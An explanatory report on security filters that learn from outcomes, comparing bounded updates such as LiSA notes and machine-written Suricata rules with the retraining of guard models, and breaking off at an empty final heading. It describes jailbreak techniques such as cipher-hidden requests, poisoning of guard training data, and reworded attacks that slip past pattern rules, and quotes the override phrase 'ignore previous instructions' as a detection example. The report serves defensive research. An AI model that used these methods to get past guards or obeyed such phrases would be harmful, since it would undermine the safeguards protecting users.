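# Security filters that learn from outcomes: bounded updates and open-ended learning

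## What a learning security filter is, and what can be bounded

A security filter is a program that decides whether to allow, block or flag each item it receives, such as an email, a file, a stretch of network traffic or an action that an AI agent is about to take. Older kinds include spam filters, intrusion detectors and malware scanners. A newer kind is the guard model, which screens the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system. Attackers keep changing their methods to get past filters, so operators have to keep changing the filters. A learning filter changes in response to the cases it handles or to data from a threat feed, which is a published stream of information about attacks. People disagree about how much freedom this learning can safely have.

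### Three forms of knowledge

The simplest thing a filter can hold is a list or a signature, such as addresses of hostile servers, fingerprints of malicious files, or byte strings that occur in a known attack. The feeds URLhaus and Feodo Tracker, for example, publish addresses that malware uses. Such lists are quick to produce, but they lose coverage as soon as attackers move to new servers (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026, *RuleAutoPilot*).

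Rules in a fixed language can express more. Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector, reads rules that consist of an action, a header and options. One published rule targets Sakabota, malware that contacts its controllers through the domain antivirus-update.top. The action is "alert", the header restricts the rule to domain lookups leaving the monitored network, and the options name the field to inspect and the text to find there. Other Suricata rules count events. One fires only when a single internal machine opens at least 70 connections to port 135 within 60 seconds. YARA, a comparable language for files, lets an analyst require certain bytes at an exact position (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026, *GenTI*).

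A trained model's knowledge is stored in numerical weights fitted to labelled examples, so there is no single line that a person could read or delete. Hadi and colleagues report that operators of network filters still rarely trust such models in production, because their decisions are opaque and they can raise many false alarms. Many organisations still rely mainly on written rules.

A detection rule is any stated condition that makes a filter act, such as a byte pattern, a line in Suricata's language or a sentence of instructions to a language model.

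### The update loop

Filters change through an update loop: observe a case, label it, derive a change, test the change, release it and watch the result. Suppose the Sakabota malware reaches an office computer before any rule covers it. It looks up its domain, Suricata raises no alert, and the attack gets through. Later an analyst finds the suspicious file, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and records the network traffic.

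Labelling that recording is hard because most of the traffic an infected machine sends is ordinary. Ur Rehman and colleagues collected 1,296 malware recordings containing 131,787 traffic flows, only 5.3% of which triggered an expert-written rule. Their system, RuleAutoPilot, automates the work from this point on. It first drops every flow that resembles the traffic of known harmless programs, which removes 88.8% of the background but also 2.0% of the relevant flows. A language model then reads the remaining flows and drafts a rule for anything that looks both hostile and stable enough to match again, such as the domain name in the Sakabota case.

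The draft rule has to pass three tests. Suricata must load it without a syntax error, it must fire on the recording it came from, and it must not fire on a store of harmless traffic. Running a proposed rule over stored traffic is called a backtest. The system sends a failing rule back for repair up to three times, then discards it if it still fails.

Ur Rehman and colleagues switched these tests on one at a time to measure each one's effect. They scored the rules by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks the rules catch, using expert rules as the standard. Replaying the malware recording raised F1 from 0.456 to 0.537. Replaying harmless traffic hardly changed F1, but it cut the share of harmless recordings that set off an alarm from 0.128% to 0.006%. The final F1 of 0.539 is still far from expert work. With a stronger language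 model, Claude Opus 5, the system reached 0.656 on a subset of 200 recordings. None of these experiments involved an attacker who knew about the system and shaped traffic to evade its rules.

Operators can choose how to release an update. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for its customers, normally runs a new rule for a week in a mode that only logs matches, so customers can look for mistakes before the rule blocks anything. Another way to catch mistakes early is a staged release, in which the update goes to a small group of machines first and spreads only if nothing goes wrong.

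Emergencies shorten this process. On 3 December 2025 researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw that let an attacker run code on many web servers without logging in, and within five days there were signs that intruders were active on vulnerable machines. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) of 3 December says the company had deployed a rule to block the attack the day before the disclosure. Its *WAF Release* (2025) of 10 December announced an improved version of the detection and added two general ones, one that began blocking immediately and one that was switched off at release.

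Users supply much of the evidence at the watching stage. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, studied almost nine years of updates to a public rule set. In a typical case from April 2016, a user complained that a rule about suspicious file-transfer banners kept firing on ordinary mail traffic on port 110, and the maintainers excluded that port within two days. Many rules for known vulnerabilities appeared on the day of disclosure, but a sizeable share came two weeks or more later. Maintainers also added rules far more often than they removed them.

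If an update turns out badly, the operator can revert the filter to an earlier known state. Reversion differs from a rollback attack, in which an attacker feeds a client old data so that it misses newer protections.

### False alarms and base rates

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter treats as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it treats as harmless. The two do not trade off evenly, because attacks are rare.

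If a filter sees 1,000,000 items a day and 100 of them are attacks, a rule with a false positive rate as low as 0.1% will still raise about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless items. Even if the rule catches every attack, only about 9% of its alarms will be real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.01%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument with a still less favourable example. A small site logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events. A false alarm rate of 0.1% then produces about 100 false alarms for two true ones, so roughly 2% of alarms are real. Cutting the rate to 0.001% raises that share to 66% if the detector catches every intrusion, and to 58% if it catches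 only 70% of them. A large drop in detection therefore reduces the share of real alarms much less than a small rise in the false alarm rate does. Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop responding long before the share fell to 2%.

This means that if a learning filter adds one rule that is slightly too broad, the false alarms can hide all the useful ones. RuleAutoPilot's two false-alarm rates are for whole recordings, so converting them to single items is rough, but at those rates a million harmless items would produce 1,280 false alarms without the last test and 60 with it.

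### From hand-written rules to generated ones

The first filters depended on people who studied attacks and wrote down what the attacks had in common. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing spam rules by hand, and recalls in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that the early gains were easy. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few per cent were very hard to catch, and each time he tightened the rules, they caught more legitimate mail. He considered losing a real message about ten times worse than receiving a spam.

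His alternative was to count. The program took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and worked out, for every word, the probability *p* that a message containing it was spam. For a new message it picked the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₁₅)]

In Graham's mail, "madam" scored 0.99 and "continuation", a programming term, scored 0.01. A message containing only those two words would score 0.5, because they cancel out. The program treated a message as spam if it scored above 0.9. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and, on his own mail, produced no false positives. He proposed giving users two delete buttons, an ordinary one and one for spam, so that every deletion would also label the message. The word counts would then adjust as spammers changed their vocabulary, without anyone writing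 a rule.

In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham later credited two papers from 1998 with earlier work on the idea. The better of the two described a filter that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. The method only became popular after 2002.

Network defenders had a more urgent reason to automate, because internet worms spread by themselves while experts wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm's release. Early generators such as Honeycomb, Autograph and EarlyBird searched suspicious traffic for one long byte string that every copy of a worm shared. Copies of a worm that re-encodes itself at each infection share no such string, but in *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song observed that they still share several short ones. To break into a server, the attack must contain the keywords that lead the server to the faulty code, and often an address that redirects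 its execution, and these bytes cannot vary much.

Polygraph starts with a pool of suspicious traffic and a pool of harmless traffic. It extracts the distinct byte strings, two bytes or longer, that recur across the suspicious samples. The simplest kind of signature is the set of strings that occur in every sample, and a stricter kind also requires the strings to appear in the same order. A third kind gives each string a score and matches traffic whose total exceeds a threshold. If the suspicious pool contains several worms or some harmless traffic, the program first groups similar samples, using the harmless pool to reject any grouping whose signature would cause too many false positives.

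For one attack on the Apache web server, the longest string common to all samples was part of the normal web protocol and matched 92.5% of innocent requests. The best single string matched 0.008%. Requiring all the shared strings lowered this to 0.0024%, and requiring them in the right order lowered it to 0.0008%, or 8 false alarms per million requests. Three samples were enough to find the correct signature every time. With two, the signature included strings that the samples shared only by coincidence, so it missed all other copies of the worm. Newsome and colleagues foresaw that a worm's author might plant such coincidences on purpose.

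### Five things that can be bounded

A bounded update is a change that someone has limited in advance and an operator can undo. In open-ended learning, the system itself chooses what to learn from, what to change, and when to release the change. Moving from the first to the second involves at least five separate decisions.

Operators can limit what may change in a filter, from one entry on a list to every weight in a model. They can limit which evidence the filter learns from, whether that is incidents an analyst has confirmed, complaints from any user, or all incoming traffic. They can cap the size of each change, for instance by limiting how much the filter's accuracy on older attacks may drop. They can have a person or an automatic test approve changes, or require no approval. Undoing a change can involve anything from deleting one line to restoring a whole model.

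Two guard models from 2026 combine these decisions in nearly opposite ways. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for AI agents that collects written policy notes from its own mistakes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, the system that retrains the commercial guard model of the Chinese security company Sangfor.

| | LiSA | SESG |
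|---|---|---|
| What may change | Written notes only; the model's weights stay fixed | Every weight of a 1.7-billion-parameter model |
| Which evidence counts | Mistakes that users report, including wrong reports | Threats that a security team has confirmed, with at least 30 examples each |
| How large a change | General notes stay out of use until enough reports support them | F1 on any earlier threat may fall by at most 5 points out of 100 |
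| Who or what approves | A confidence formula | A person at the start, an automatic test at release |
| How to undo it | Where no note applies, the original model decides alone | Return to the previous version |

LiSA uses a confidence score instead of an approver to decide which general notes reach the model. For a note with *s* supporting reports and *c* contradicting ones, it represents the note's unknown reliability with the probability distribution Beta(1+s, 1+c) and takes a cautious value from the low end as the score. If that value is the fifth percentile, for example, a note with no contradicting reports scores 0.22 with one supporting report and 0.87 with twenty. When Kim and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the reports, LiSA reached an F1 of 0.917 with this check and 0.854 without it, compared with 0.818 for the unadapted model. By design, narrow notes about cases where similar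 reports conflict skip the check and go to the model with their counts attached.

SESG has far fewer limits on what it can change. After a person confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, and the guard model trains on these and on examples kept from earlier rounds. A new version goes live if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and stays within the limit on the old ones. If it scores below 90, the system generates new data, and if it scores between 90 and 95, the system adds a corrective round of training. After a second failure, people take over. A round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Automating the confirmation step would save more time, but Ming and colleagues keep it manual because they believe it is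 what keeps the evidence clean.

Each system is more bounded than the other in one respect. LiSA can change very little, but any user who files a report can influence it, and its published procedure doesn't include human review of its notes. SESG can change everything in the model, but it learns from evidence that a person has checked.

### Three dangers and three positions

One reason to let a security filter learn is threat shift, a change in attacks or ordinary traffic that makes an unchanged rule less accurate. But learning also exposes the filter to poisoning, in which someone supplies examples, labels or feed entries chosen to make it learn something wrong. Axelsson noted in 2000 that an attacker might teach a self-learning detector to accept his activities as normal. Learning can also go wrong without an attacker, through rule drift, the gradual movement of a filter's learned rules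 away from what its operators intended.

Supporters of bounded updates accept learning from outcomes if someone has set limits on all five counts beforehand and each change passes a test before it takes effect. Supporters of learning with little human involvement say that attacks now change faster than people can review updates, so the system should find, make and release most changes itself. Supporters of fixed rules say that a filter should not learn from traffic at all, because attackers write some of it, and that its rules should change only when people decide to change them.

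## The case for bounded updates

Supporters of bounded updates want a filter to improve from experience through lessons that are small, readable, backed by evidence and easy to remove. They worry that without learning, a filter will repeat its mistakes, because nobody can write down in advance what every organisation will consider acceptable. They also worry that a filter that learns freely may generalise from a handful of cases and begin to block legitimate work or let attacks through. Kim and colleagues call their method, LiSA, "a practical middle ground".

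Armorer Guard, a scanner that runs on the user's own machine and checks what passes into and out of an AI agent, is a small-scale example of bounded updates. If it flags a harmless security manual, the user can record a false positive, and the scanner will let the manual through from the next scan onwards. But user corrections cannot turn off alarms for passwords or other credentials, for the disclosure of credentials, or for dangerous tool calls.

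The correction also stays on that machine. Armorer Labs explains in *Armorer Guard Learning Loop* that it retrains the shared model only on feedback that someone has reviewed, because malicious or careless feedback could otherwise teach the scanner to allow what it should block. One user's mistake can therefore weaken that user's installation, but it can affect others only if a reviewer approves it. The company has published the design without measurements of how well it works.

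### How LiSA turns mistakes into notes

LiSA, which researchers at Google and Seoul National University published in May 2026, applies the same caution to a guard model that keeps accumulating lessons. The guard allows or refuses an agent's proposed actions, such as sending a client's details to a colleague. In the experiments, the guard ran on a small, fast model that stayed fixed, either Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5.

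During the day, users report decisions they think were wrong. In the evening a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the new reports and writes up to three general notes, which Kim and colleagues call broad policy items. Each note has a plain-language statement, a recommended decision, and counts of the cases that support and contradict it. One note from the experiments allows people in confidential roles to share general information, such as event schedules, if they disclose no protected data. It had 170 supporting cases and 2 contradicting ones.

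General notes fail where similar cases have different right answers. Several reports in the experiments concerned someone telling others that a friend had attended a public lecture. Sharing this was fine when the event was an ordinary lecture or an interfaith dialogue, but not when a fringe group with radical beliefs had organised it, so a single note would give the wrong answer for one kind of event. LiSA therefore groups reported cases by similarity of meaning and looks for groups that contain both answers. For each such group, it produces one local rule per answer, listing the details that separate the two, by filling in a fixed template rather than using a language model.

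When a new request arrives, LiSA looks up the stored material closest to it in meaning. The guard model receives at most two general notes that have passed a confidence test, two local rules and five similar past cases. Before deciding, the model must mark each item as apply, skip, override or uncertain. If no general note passes the test and no local rule is close enough, the base model decides alone.

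LiSA also rebuilds its collection every evening from all the reports so far. It merges notes that mean nearly the same thing, adds up their counts and regenerates the local rules. Each merged group keeps the wording of its most typical note, so no model rewrites old notes. This makes the collection easy to read, but an operator who deleted only the finished note would probably see it return at the next rebuild, because LiSA keeps the original drafts and reports.

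### How much evidence a note needs

A note with one supporting case and no contradictions has been right every time, and so has a note with thirty. Raw accuracy cannot tell them apart, which is why LiSA uses the Beta(1+s, 1+c) score instead. The formula starts from the assumption that every value of a note's true reliability, θ, between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and Kim and colleagues take the 5% quantile (the fifth percentile) as the score. With no contradictions it is easy to work out. The probability that θ lies below some value *x* is then x^(s+1), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

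confidence = 0.05^(1/(s+1))

One supporting case gives a score of about 0.22, ten give 0.76 and thirty give 0.91.

Kim and colleagues let a general note reach the guard model once its score is at least 0.55. A note with four supporting cases and no contradicting ones scores 0.549, just below the threshold, while a note with five scores 0.61. A note with one contradicting case needs about seven supporting cases to pass, and a note with five contradicting cases needs about fifteen. Operators can set different thresholds for notes that recommend allowing and notes that recommend refusing, but the experiments used 0.55 for both, so they don't show how well separate thresholds would work.

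If the assumptions hold, a note in use has at most a 5% chance of being right less than 55% of the time. This is a low bar, but most notes should do much better. For example, a note that has just passed with five supporting cases is expected to be wrong one time in seven. Kim and colleagues offer the threshold as a starting point for operators to adjust.

The formula also assumes that each case is separate evidence about the note, but LiSA's counting method does not ensure this. It treats all the reports from one day as a single batch. A new note starts with credit for every report in the batch whose corrected answer matches the note's recommendation, even if the report concerned something else. Suppose five users report wrongly refused requests on the same day, each on a different subject, and nobody reports a wrongly allowed one. A note written that evening to allow one of these kinds of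 request could be in use the next morning, though only one of the five reports concerned that kind of request.

### Tests of LiSA

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment with three sets of test cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test judgements about whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information in a given context, and AgentHarm covers harmful behaviour by agents. The guard handled 50 requests a day for ten days on each privacy set, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. At the end of each day, it received corrections for the cases it got wrong and updated its notes. The researchers then scored it on cases it had not learned from, 500 for each privacy set and 116 for AgentHarm.

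The researchers compared LiSA with the unadapted model and three other ways of remembering mistakes. AGrail keeps a checklist, Synapse stores corrected cases and looks up similar ones, and ReasoningBank turns mistakes into general lessons without testing how well supported those lessons are. Other teams had designed Synapse and ReasoningBank for longer agent tasks, so the researchers adapted them. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "allow" decisions and the F1 for "refuse" decisions. They are for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the final day, averaged over the three sets and five runs.

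| Method | All reports correct | 10% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Unadapted model | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

ReasoningBank was the strongest alternative to LiSA when all reports were correct, but it performed worse than Synapse when 20% were wrong. One wrong report can affect many later decisions if it produces a general lesson, while a wrong stored case affects only the requests that resemble it. LiSA kept most of the benefit of general lessons without the same drop in performance.

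Removing parts of LiSA showed where its gains came from. With correct reports, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the confidence test lowered it only to 0.959, though results then varied about twice as much between runs. The test helped more when reports were wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, judging notes by raw accuracy raised the score from 0.854 to 0.883, a little under half the gain from the Beta rule. When Flash-Lite wrote the notes instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score with correct reports dropped to 0.915, so the confidence test does not make up for badly written notes.

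Each label was flipped independently with a 20% chance, so the chance that five given reports are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But a person with five accounts can file five matching false reports whenever they like. The experiment therefore measures tolerance of careless users, not of deliberate poisoning, which is a harder problem.

The simulated users also reported every mistake. In practice, someone whose request is wrongly refused will notice at once, while a leak may go unseen, so real reports could push the guard towards allowing too much. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be late, biased or dependent on one another.

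### Machine-written rules in a fixed language

A guard model can misread a LiSA note, since the note is only advice in ordinary language. Another way to bound learning is to have a language model write rules for an existing filter such as Suricata. Suricata rejects rules with faulty syntax and applies valid ones the same way every time. An analyst can read a rule, test it separately and delete it.

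*GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to attacks on websites and aims to address two problems. The first is that experts take a long time to write rules by hand. When the WannaCry worm spread in 2017, for example, detection rules were not widely available until 11 days after the flaw it used was disclosed. The second is that automatic generators often write a new rule for every new sample, which fills the rule set with near-duplicates.

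GRIDAI first runs each new attack sample against its existing rules. If none fires, a language model judges whether the sample is a variant of an attack that one of the rules was meant to catch. If so, the system repairs that rule. Otherwise it writes several candidate rules, tries them in Suricata and keeps the best one that works.

Each rule is stored with an attack sample, and a repaired rule must match both that sample and the new one. This limits the damage when the model mistakes an unrelated attack for a variant, because a rule that matches both attacks is hard to write and the repair tends to fail. After repeated failures, the system keeps the old rule unchanged and writes a separate one.

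For their main test, Li and colleagues used traffic from a cyber defence exercise. GRIDAI learned from 75 attack samples of 43 types and produced 27 rules. Those rules caught 206 of 216 further attacks, or 95.4%, and raised no alarms on more than 18,000 harmless samples. The best of three older generators caught 43 attacks, but these methods were at a disadvantage because they look for statistical patterns and had at most four examples of each attack type.

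Removing any one of its safeguards made GRIDAI perform worse. Without repairs, it wrote 73 rules that caught almost as many attacks as the full system but raised far more duplicate alerts and fired on 1.4% of the harmless samples. Without trial runs in Suricata, detection fell to 72.2% and 14% of the rules would not load. Without the stored attack samples, detection fell to 86.6% and the rules fired on 0.9% of the harmless samples.

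GRIDAI runs without human review and learns only from attack samples, so it has no harmless traffic to test its rules against. It raised no false alarms on about 18,000 harmless samples, which is encouraging, but a false positive rate of up to about 0.017% could plausibly produce the same result. At that rate, a million harmless items would set off about 170 false alarms. RuleAutoPilot does test each rule, by replaying harmless traffic before accepting it, and this step cut its false alarms about twentyfold.

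Ur Rehman and colleagues also tested whether such limits reduce the quality of the rules. They gave Claude Opus 5 the same 200 malware recordings inside two systems. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, let the model explore each recording freely, while RuleAutoPilot selected the traffic the model saw and tested the rules it wrote. Claude Code's rules covered more of the relevant traffic, 97% against 83%, but they flagged eleven times as many flows as the expert rules did, compared with one and a half times for RuleAutoPilot. Overall, the more constrained RuleAutoPilot did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.656 against 0.623, and it used about a fortieth of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

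Part of RuleAutoPilot's advantage is that it doesn't have to write a rule for every recording. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, it wrote no rule for 42 of the 200 recordings, usually because it classified all the traffic as background. Given recordings of 191 harmless programs, it wrote only one rule, for a connection that used outdated encryption.

The model's rules also worked on other samples of the same malware family, though not as well as the expert rules (F1 of 0.67 versus 0.75). The model was probably not just recalling published rules, since its F1 on the 1,116 recordings of malware that appeared after its training data ended was 0.533, almost the same as for the whole collection.

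Both teams, however, chose attacks that experts had already written rules for. Li and colleagues used the public Emerging Threats rules to pick attacks out of the exercise traffic, and every malware recording in the RuleAutoPilot study triggers at least one rule from the same source. The results show that machines can recreate much of what experts have written, but they give little idea of how the same systems would do on an attack the experts had missed.

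### Agent Threat Rules and its subscribers

Agent Threat Rules, an open project that publishes detection rules for AI agents, involves people in the process. Each rule is a file in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and contains a text pattern, the place to look for it, and examples that should and should not trigger the rule. One rule matches the phrase "ignore previous instructions". It must trigger on a message that uses the phrase to ask for the agent's hidden instructions, but not on "Please ignore the typo in my previous message". The project's documentation, reproduced in Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, requires at least one example of each kind for an experimental rule and five for a stable one.

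Agent Threat Rules' *Contribute* describes how the project creates a rule. After someone spots a new attack, a language model analyses it and drafts a rule with test cases. People review the draft, a test checks it for false positives, and the project merges it into the published set, after which "[e]very downstream engine updates."

For now, the project depends on a single maintainer, Adam Lin. He discloses in his Manifund funding proposal, *Agent Threat Rules*, that he also founded PanGuard, a commercial product based on the rules.

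The process can be fast. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. Four days later, a Microsoft coding agent proposed test cases for the flaws, and the project released two new rules a little over two hours after that. According to the project, the rules matched two of the four test cases.

The project's review ends when it merges a rule. Agent Threat Rules' *Integrate* says subscribers can then stay on a chosen version and update when ready, or scan with the latest rules automatically. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit takes in the rules every week, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. If a subscriber adopts rules automatically and adds no check of its own, the project's reviewer is the last person to judge a rule, and may know little about that subscriber's traffic.

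Another subscriber's experience shows what a second review can catch. Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast, maintains Sage, a security tool for people who write code with AI agents. Lin proposed a change to Sage, *threats*, that would add seven new rules and a weekly job to fetch updates. The job was off by default and, if switched on, would only have prepared drafts for a person to approve.

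Sage's reviewer still refused the job, which would have given outside software permission to write to Sage's code. An attacker who took over that software could then have bypassed the approval step. The reviewer was willing to let someone run the same script by hand.

The reviewer also refused three of the seven rules. One looked for `eval()` and similar commands, which are common in ordinary web programming. Another would have fired on almost any shell script, and the third on everyday phrases in technical documentation. None of the seven had produced a false positive on the project's 432 harmless samples, but the reviewer doubted that those samples resembled the work of people who write code all day. Lin dropped the weekly job and the three rules, and added tests for the other four.

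Lin, under his account name, eeee2345 (2026), proposed in *examples* building an import command into the core of Microsoft's toolkit. Microsoft's reviewer accepted it only as a separate community example because he objected to making the core product depend on an outside project.

Subscribers can also limit what a rule may do once it arrives. Agent Threat Rules introduced three settings in version 3.5.0, released in June 2026. The strictest, meant for automatic blocking, uses only the most mature rules and adds a check before they fire. Its false positive rate was roughly 0.24% on about 65,000 harmless samples. The default setting runs nearly every rule and had a rate of about 9%, so the project recommends it only for advice and evaluation. For a system that handles a million harmless items a day, those rates would mean about 2,400 false alarms a day on the strictest setting and 90,000 on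 the default.

### Slow learning and narrow formats

The main objection to bounded learning is that it adapts slowly and can only learn what its rule format can express. The evidence for the second limit is strong. In June 2026, Agent Threat Rules caught 97.2% of a collection of 650 real attempts to get models to ignore their safety rules. It caught none of the 4,360 attacks in PromptBench and PromptInject, two academic collections of reworded attacks, because its rules match fixed patterns of text. Lin told Help Net Security that every rule in those evaluations had passed its own tests, so hundreds of rules can each work as intended and still miss a whole class of attack. The project's Python version also cannot analyse sequences of events or conversations that run over several turns, according to PyPI, the site that distributes it.

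Encryption creates a similar problem for network rules. RuleAutoPilot's F1 was 0.614 on recordings where most of the traffic was readable and 0.355 where most was encrypted. Some expert rules recognise malware by a fingerprint of how it sets up an encrypted connection. The traffic alone doesn't show whether a new fingerprint belongs to malware, so a system needs outside information to write such a rule.

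The objection that bounded updates are slow is weaker. Armorer Guard applies a correction at the next scan, LiSA updates overnight, and Agent Threat Rules has published a rule within hours, while SESG, which retrains its whole model, needs 16 to 24 hours. The slow step in a bounded system is gathering evidence. LiSA holds back a general note until about five consistent cases support it, and it cannot learn from a mistake that nobody reports. An attack that does its damage the first time it gets through therefore harms its first victim before the system can learn from it.

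Supporters accept this delay because a wrong general lesson spreads easily, as ReasoningBank's results with flipped labels showed. They also point out that formats differ in what they can express. LiSA's notes can describe anything the guard model can understand, including a reworded attack, though the model may misapply them. For encrypted traffic, Ur Rehman and colleagues suggest relying more on rules about the timing and volume of connections, which encryption does not hide.

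For attacks that no rule can describe, Agent Threat Rules recommends other defences alongside the filter, such as tight control of passwords and keys, isolated environments for running code, and human approval of high-risk actions. Agent Threat Rules thus concedes that a bounded filter will miss some attacks, and this part of its reply helps only operators who have such defences.

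## The case for learning with little human involvement

Supporters of learning with little human involvement argue that filters adapt slowly because they depend on people. Attackers can use AI to produce the next version of an attack while someone is still labelling examples of the current one and testing a fix, so in this view the filter is always behind.

### The argument from attack speed

Several of the people who argue this way sell automated defences. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Curt Aubley (2026), who runs the security vendor Sevii, urges companies to let defensive AI find and repair problems at machine speed. *Why AI Defense Has to Become Autonomous*, a post from Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, notes that the sabotage worm Stuxnet took more than 18 months and over a hundred people to build. It argues that an attacker today can describe a goal and leave AI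 to plan and carry out the attack. In *Cybersecurity's Economics Are Broken. Automation Alone Won't Fix It*, Mark Hughes (2026), an executive at IBM, which also sells security services, says that attackers can build a working exploit in hours for about $2,000, but he doesn't think automation is a complete answer.

Others make the argument more cautiously. According to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), AI agents become useful to attackers once they excel in any of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, but defenders may benefit from AI too. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, warns of AI attacks that move faster than human defences. The AI security specialist Yagub Rahimov gives a similar warning in Sinkewicz's *AI expert warns 'machine-speed' cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (2026), but sees no need to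 panic.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects the argument altogether in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He points out that worms were spreading without human help long before attackers had language models, and that none of the defences that stop them requires AI.

His reply is convincing about how fast a single attack moves. Once a worm is spreading, a retraining run that takes most of a day comes too late, so protection depends on the rules already in place. But the case for learning depends more on how often new kinds of attack appear. The best figures on this come from Sangfor, the company behind SESG. Its security team could add protection by hand against three or four new threats a month. In about two months between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed attention, roughly twice what the team could have handled. These figures come from one company,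 which sells the product in question, but they do measure how often new threats appear.

Ming and colleagues also object to systems that leave the guard model fixed and only collect rules or past cases. They argue that an attack in a new form matches none of the collected rules, and that a stored case gives little protection against variants of the same attack.

### Learning from a single attack

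An experiment in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) supports that objection. It dealt with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful material it would normally refuse to provide. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release, so the researchers tried to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after someone noticed it, instead of looking for a defence that never fails.

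The researchers used six jailbreak methods. One hides the harmful request in a cipher, and another fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying. They gave the defence one successful attack of each kind. A language model summarised how each attack worked and made 1,000 attempts to imitate it with other harmful goals. The researchers then trained Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, on the imitations and on harmless prompts from real users. They set its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

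The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6%, averaged over three protected models. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the guard had trained only on other encodings. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, about 12% succeeded when the guard trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when it also trained on the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that training the guard on prompts from the same collection may have helped.

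In the same experiment, a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks and refined them until they caught the examples without blocking known harmless prompts. With one example of each kind of attack, these patterns cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained guard did. Retraining therefore seems to have an advantage when attackers vary a method.

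Rapid Response can work only after someone spots the jailbreak, and Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiment that operators could recognise harmful answers afterwards. They add that the method suits cases where each failure does little damage. Learning from a failure comes too late if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster.

*Rapid Poison* reports that Anthropic has since used the approach in production as part of its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models. It also reports that an attacker can get poisoned examples into the training data.

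### AdaptiveGuard and unusual inputs

Rapid Response needs someone to supply the first example. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step for Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. A user might tell the assistant to ignore its instructions and explain how to pass a toll point without paying.

AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier, built on the 137-million-parameter model GPT-2, that labels prompts safe or unsafe. It also measures how unusual each prompt is. The model represents a prompt *x* as a list of numbers, f(x), and calculates its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

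d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for class *c*, safe or unsafe, and Σ describes how the training prompts vary. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, such as one that only 1% of training prompts exceed, the system treats the prompt as unusual and learns from it using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

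Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten known types and 954 plain-language prompts. It reached an F1 of 96.1%, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. With one prompt per update, the guard needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new type, though the slowest type took 38. Its F1 on plain-language prompts stayed at about 85%. When a single copy learned all ten types in turn, it blocked every held-out example of each type right after learning it.

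These experiments skipped the hardest step, deciding whether an unusual prompt is an attack. The researchers updated the guard only with jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so every example had the right label. The detection scores imply that the detector also flagged about 33 of the 954 plain-language prompts, or 3.5%. In live use, someone or something would have to keep the harmless ones out of the guard's updates, and Yang and colleagues do not say who or what.

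The tests also contained no harmless prompts in unusual forms. Zulu translation was one of the ten jailbreak types, for example, so a guard that had learned to block everything in Zulu would have scored just as well.

### How SESG finds a threat

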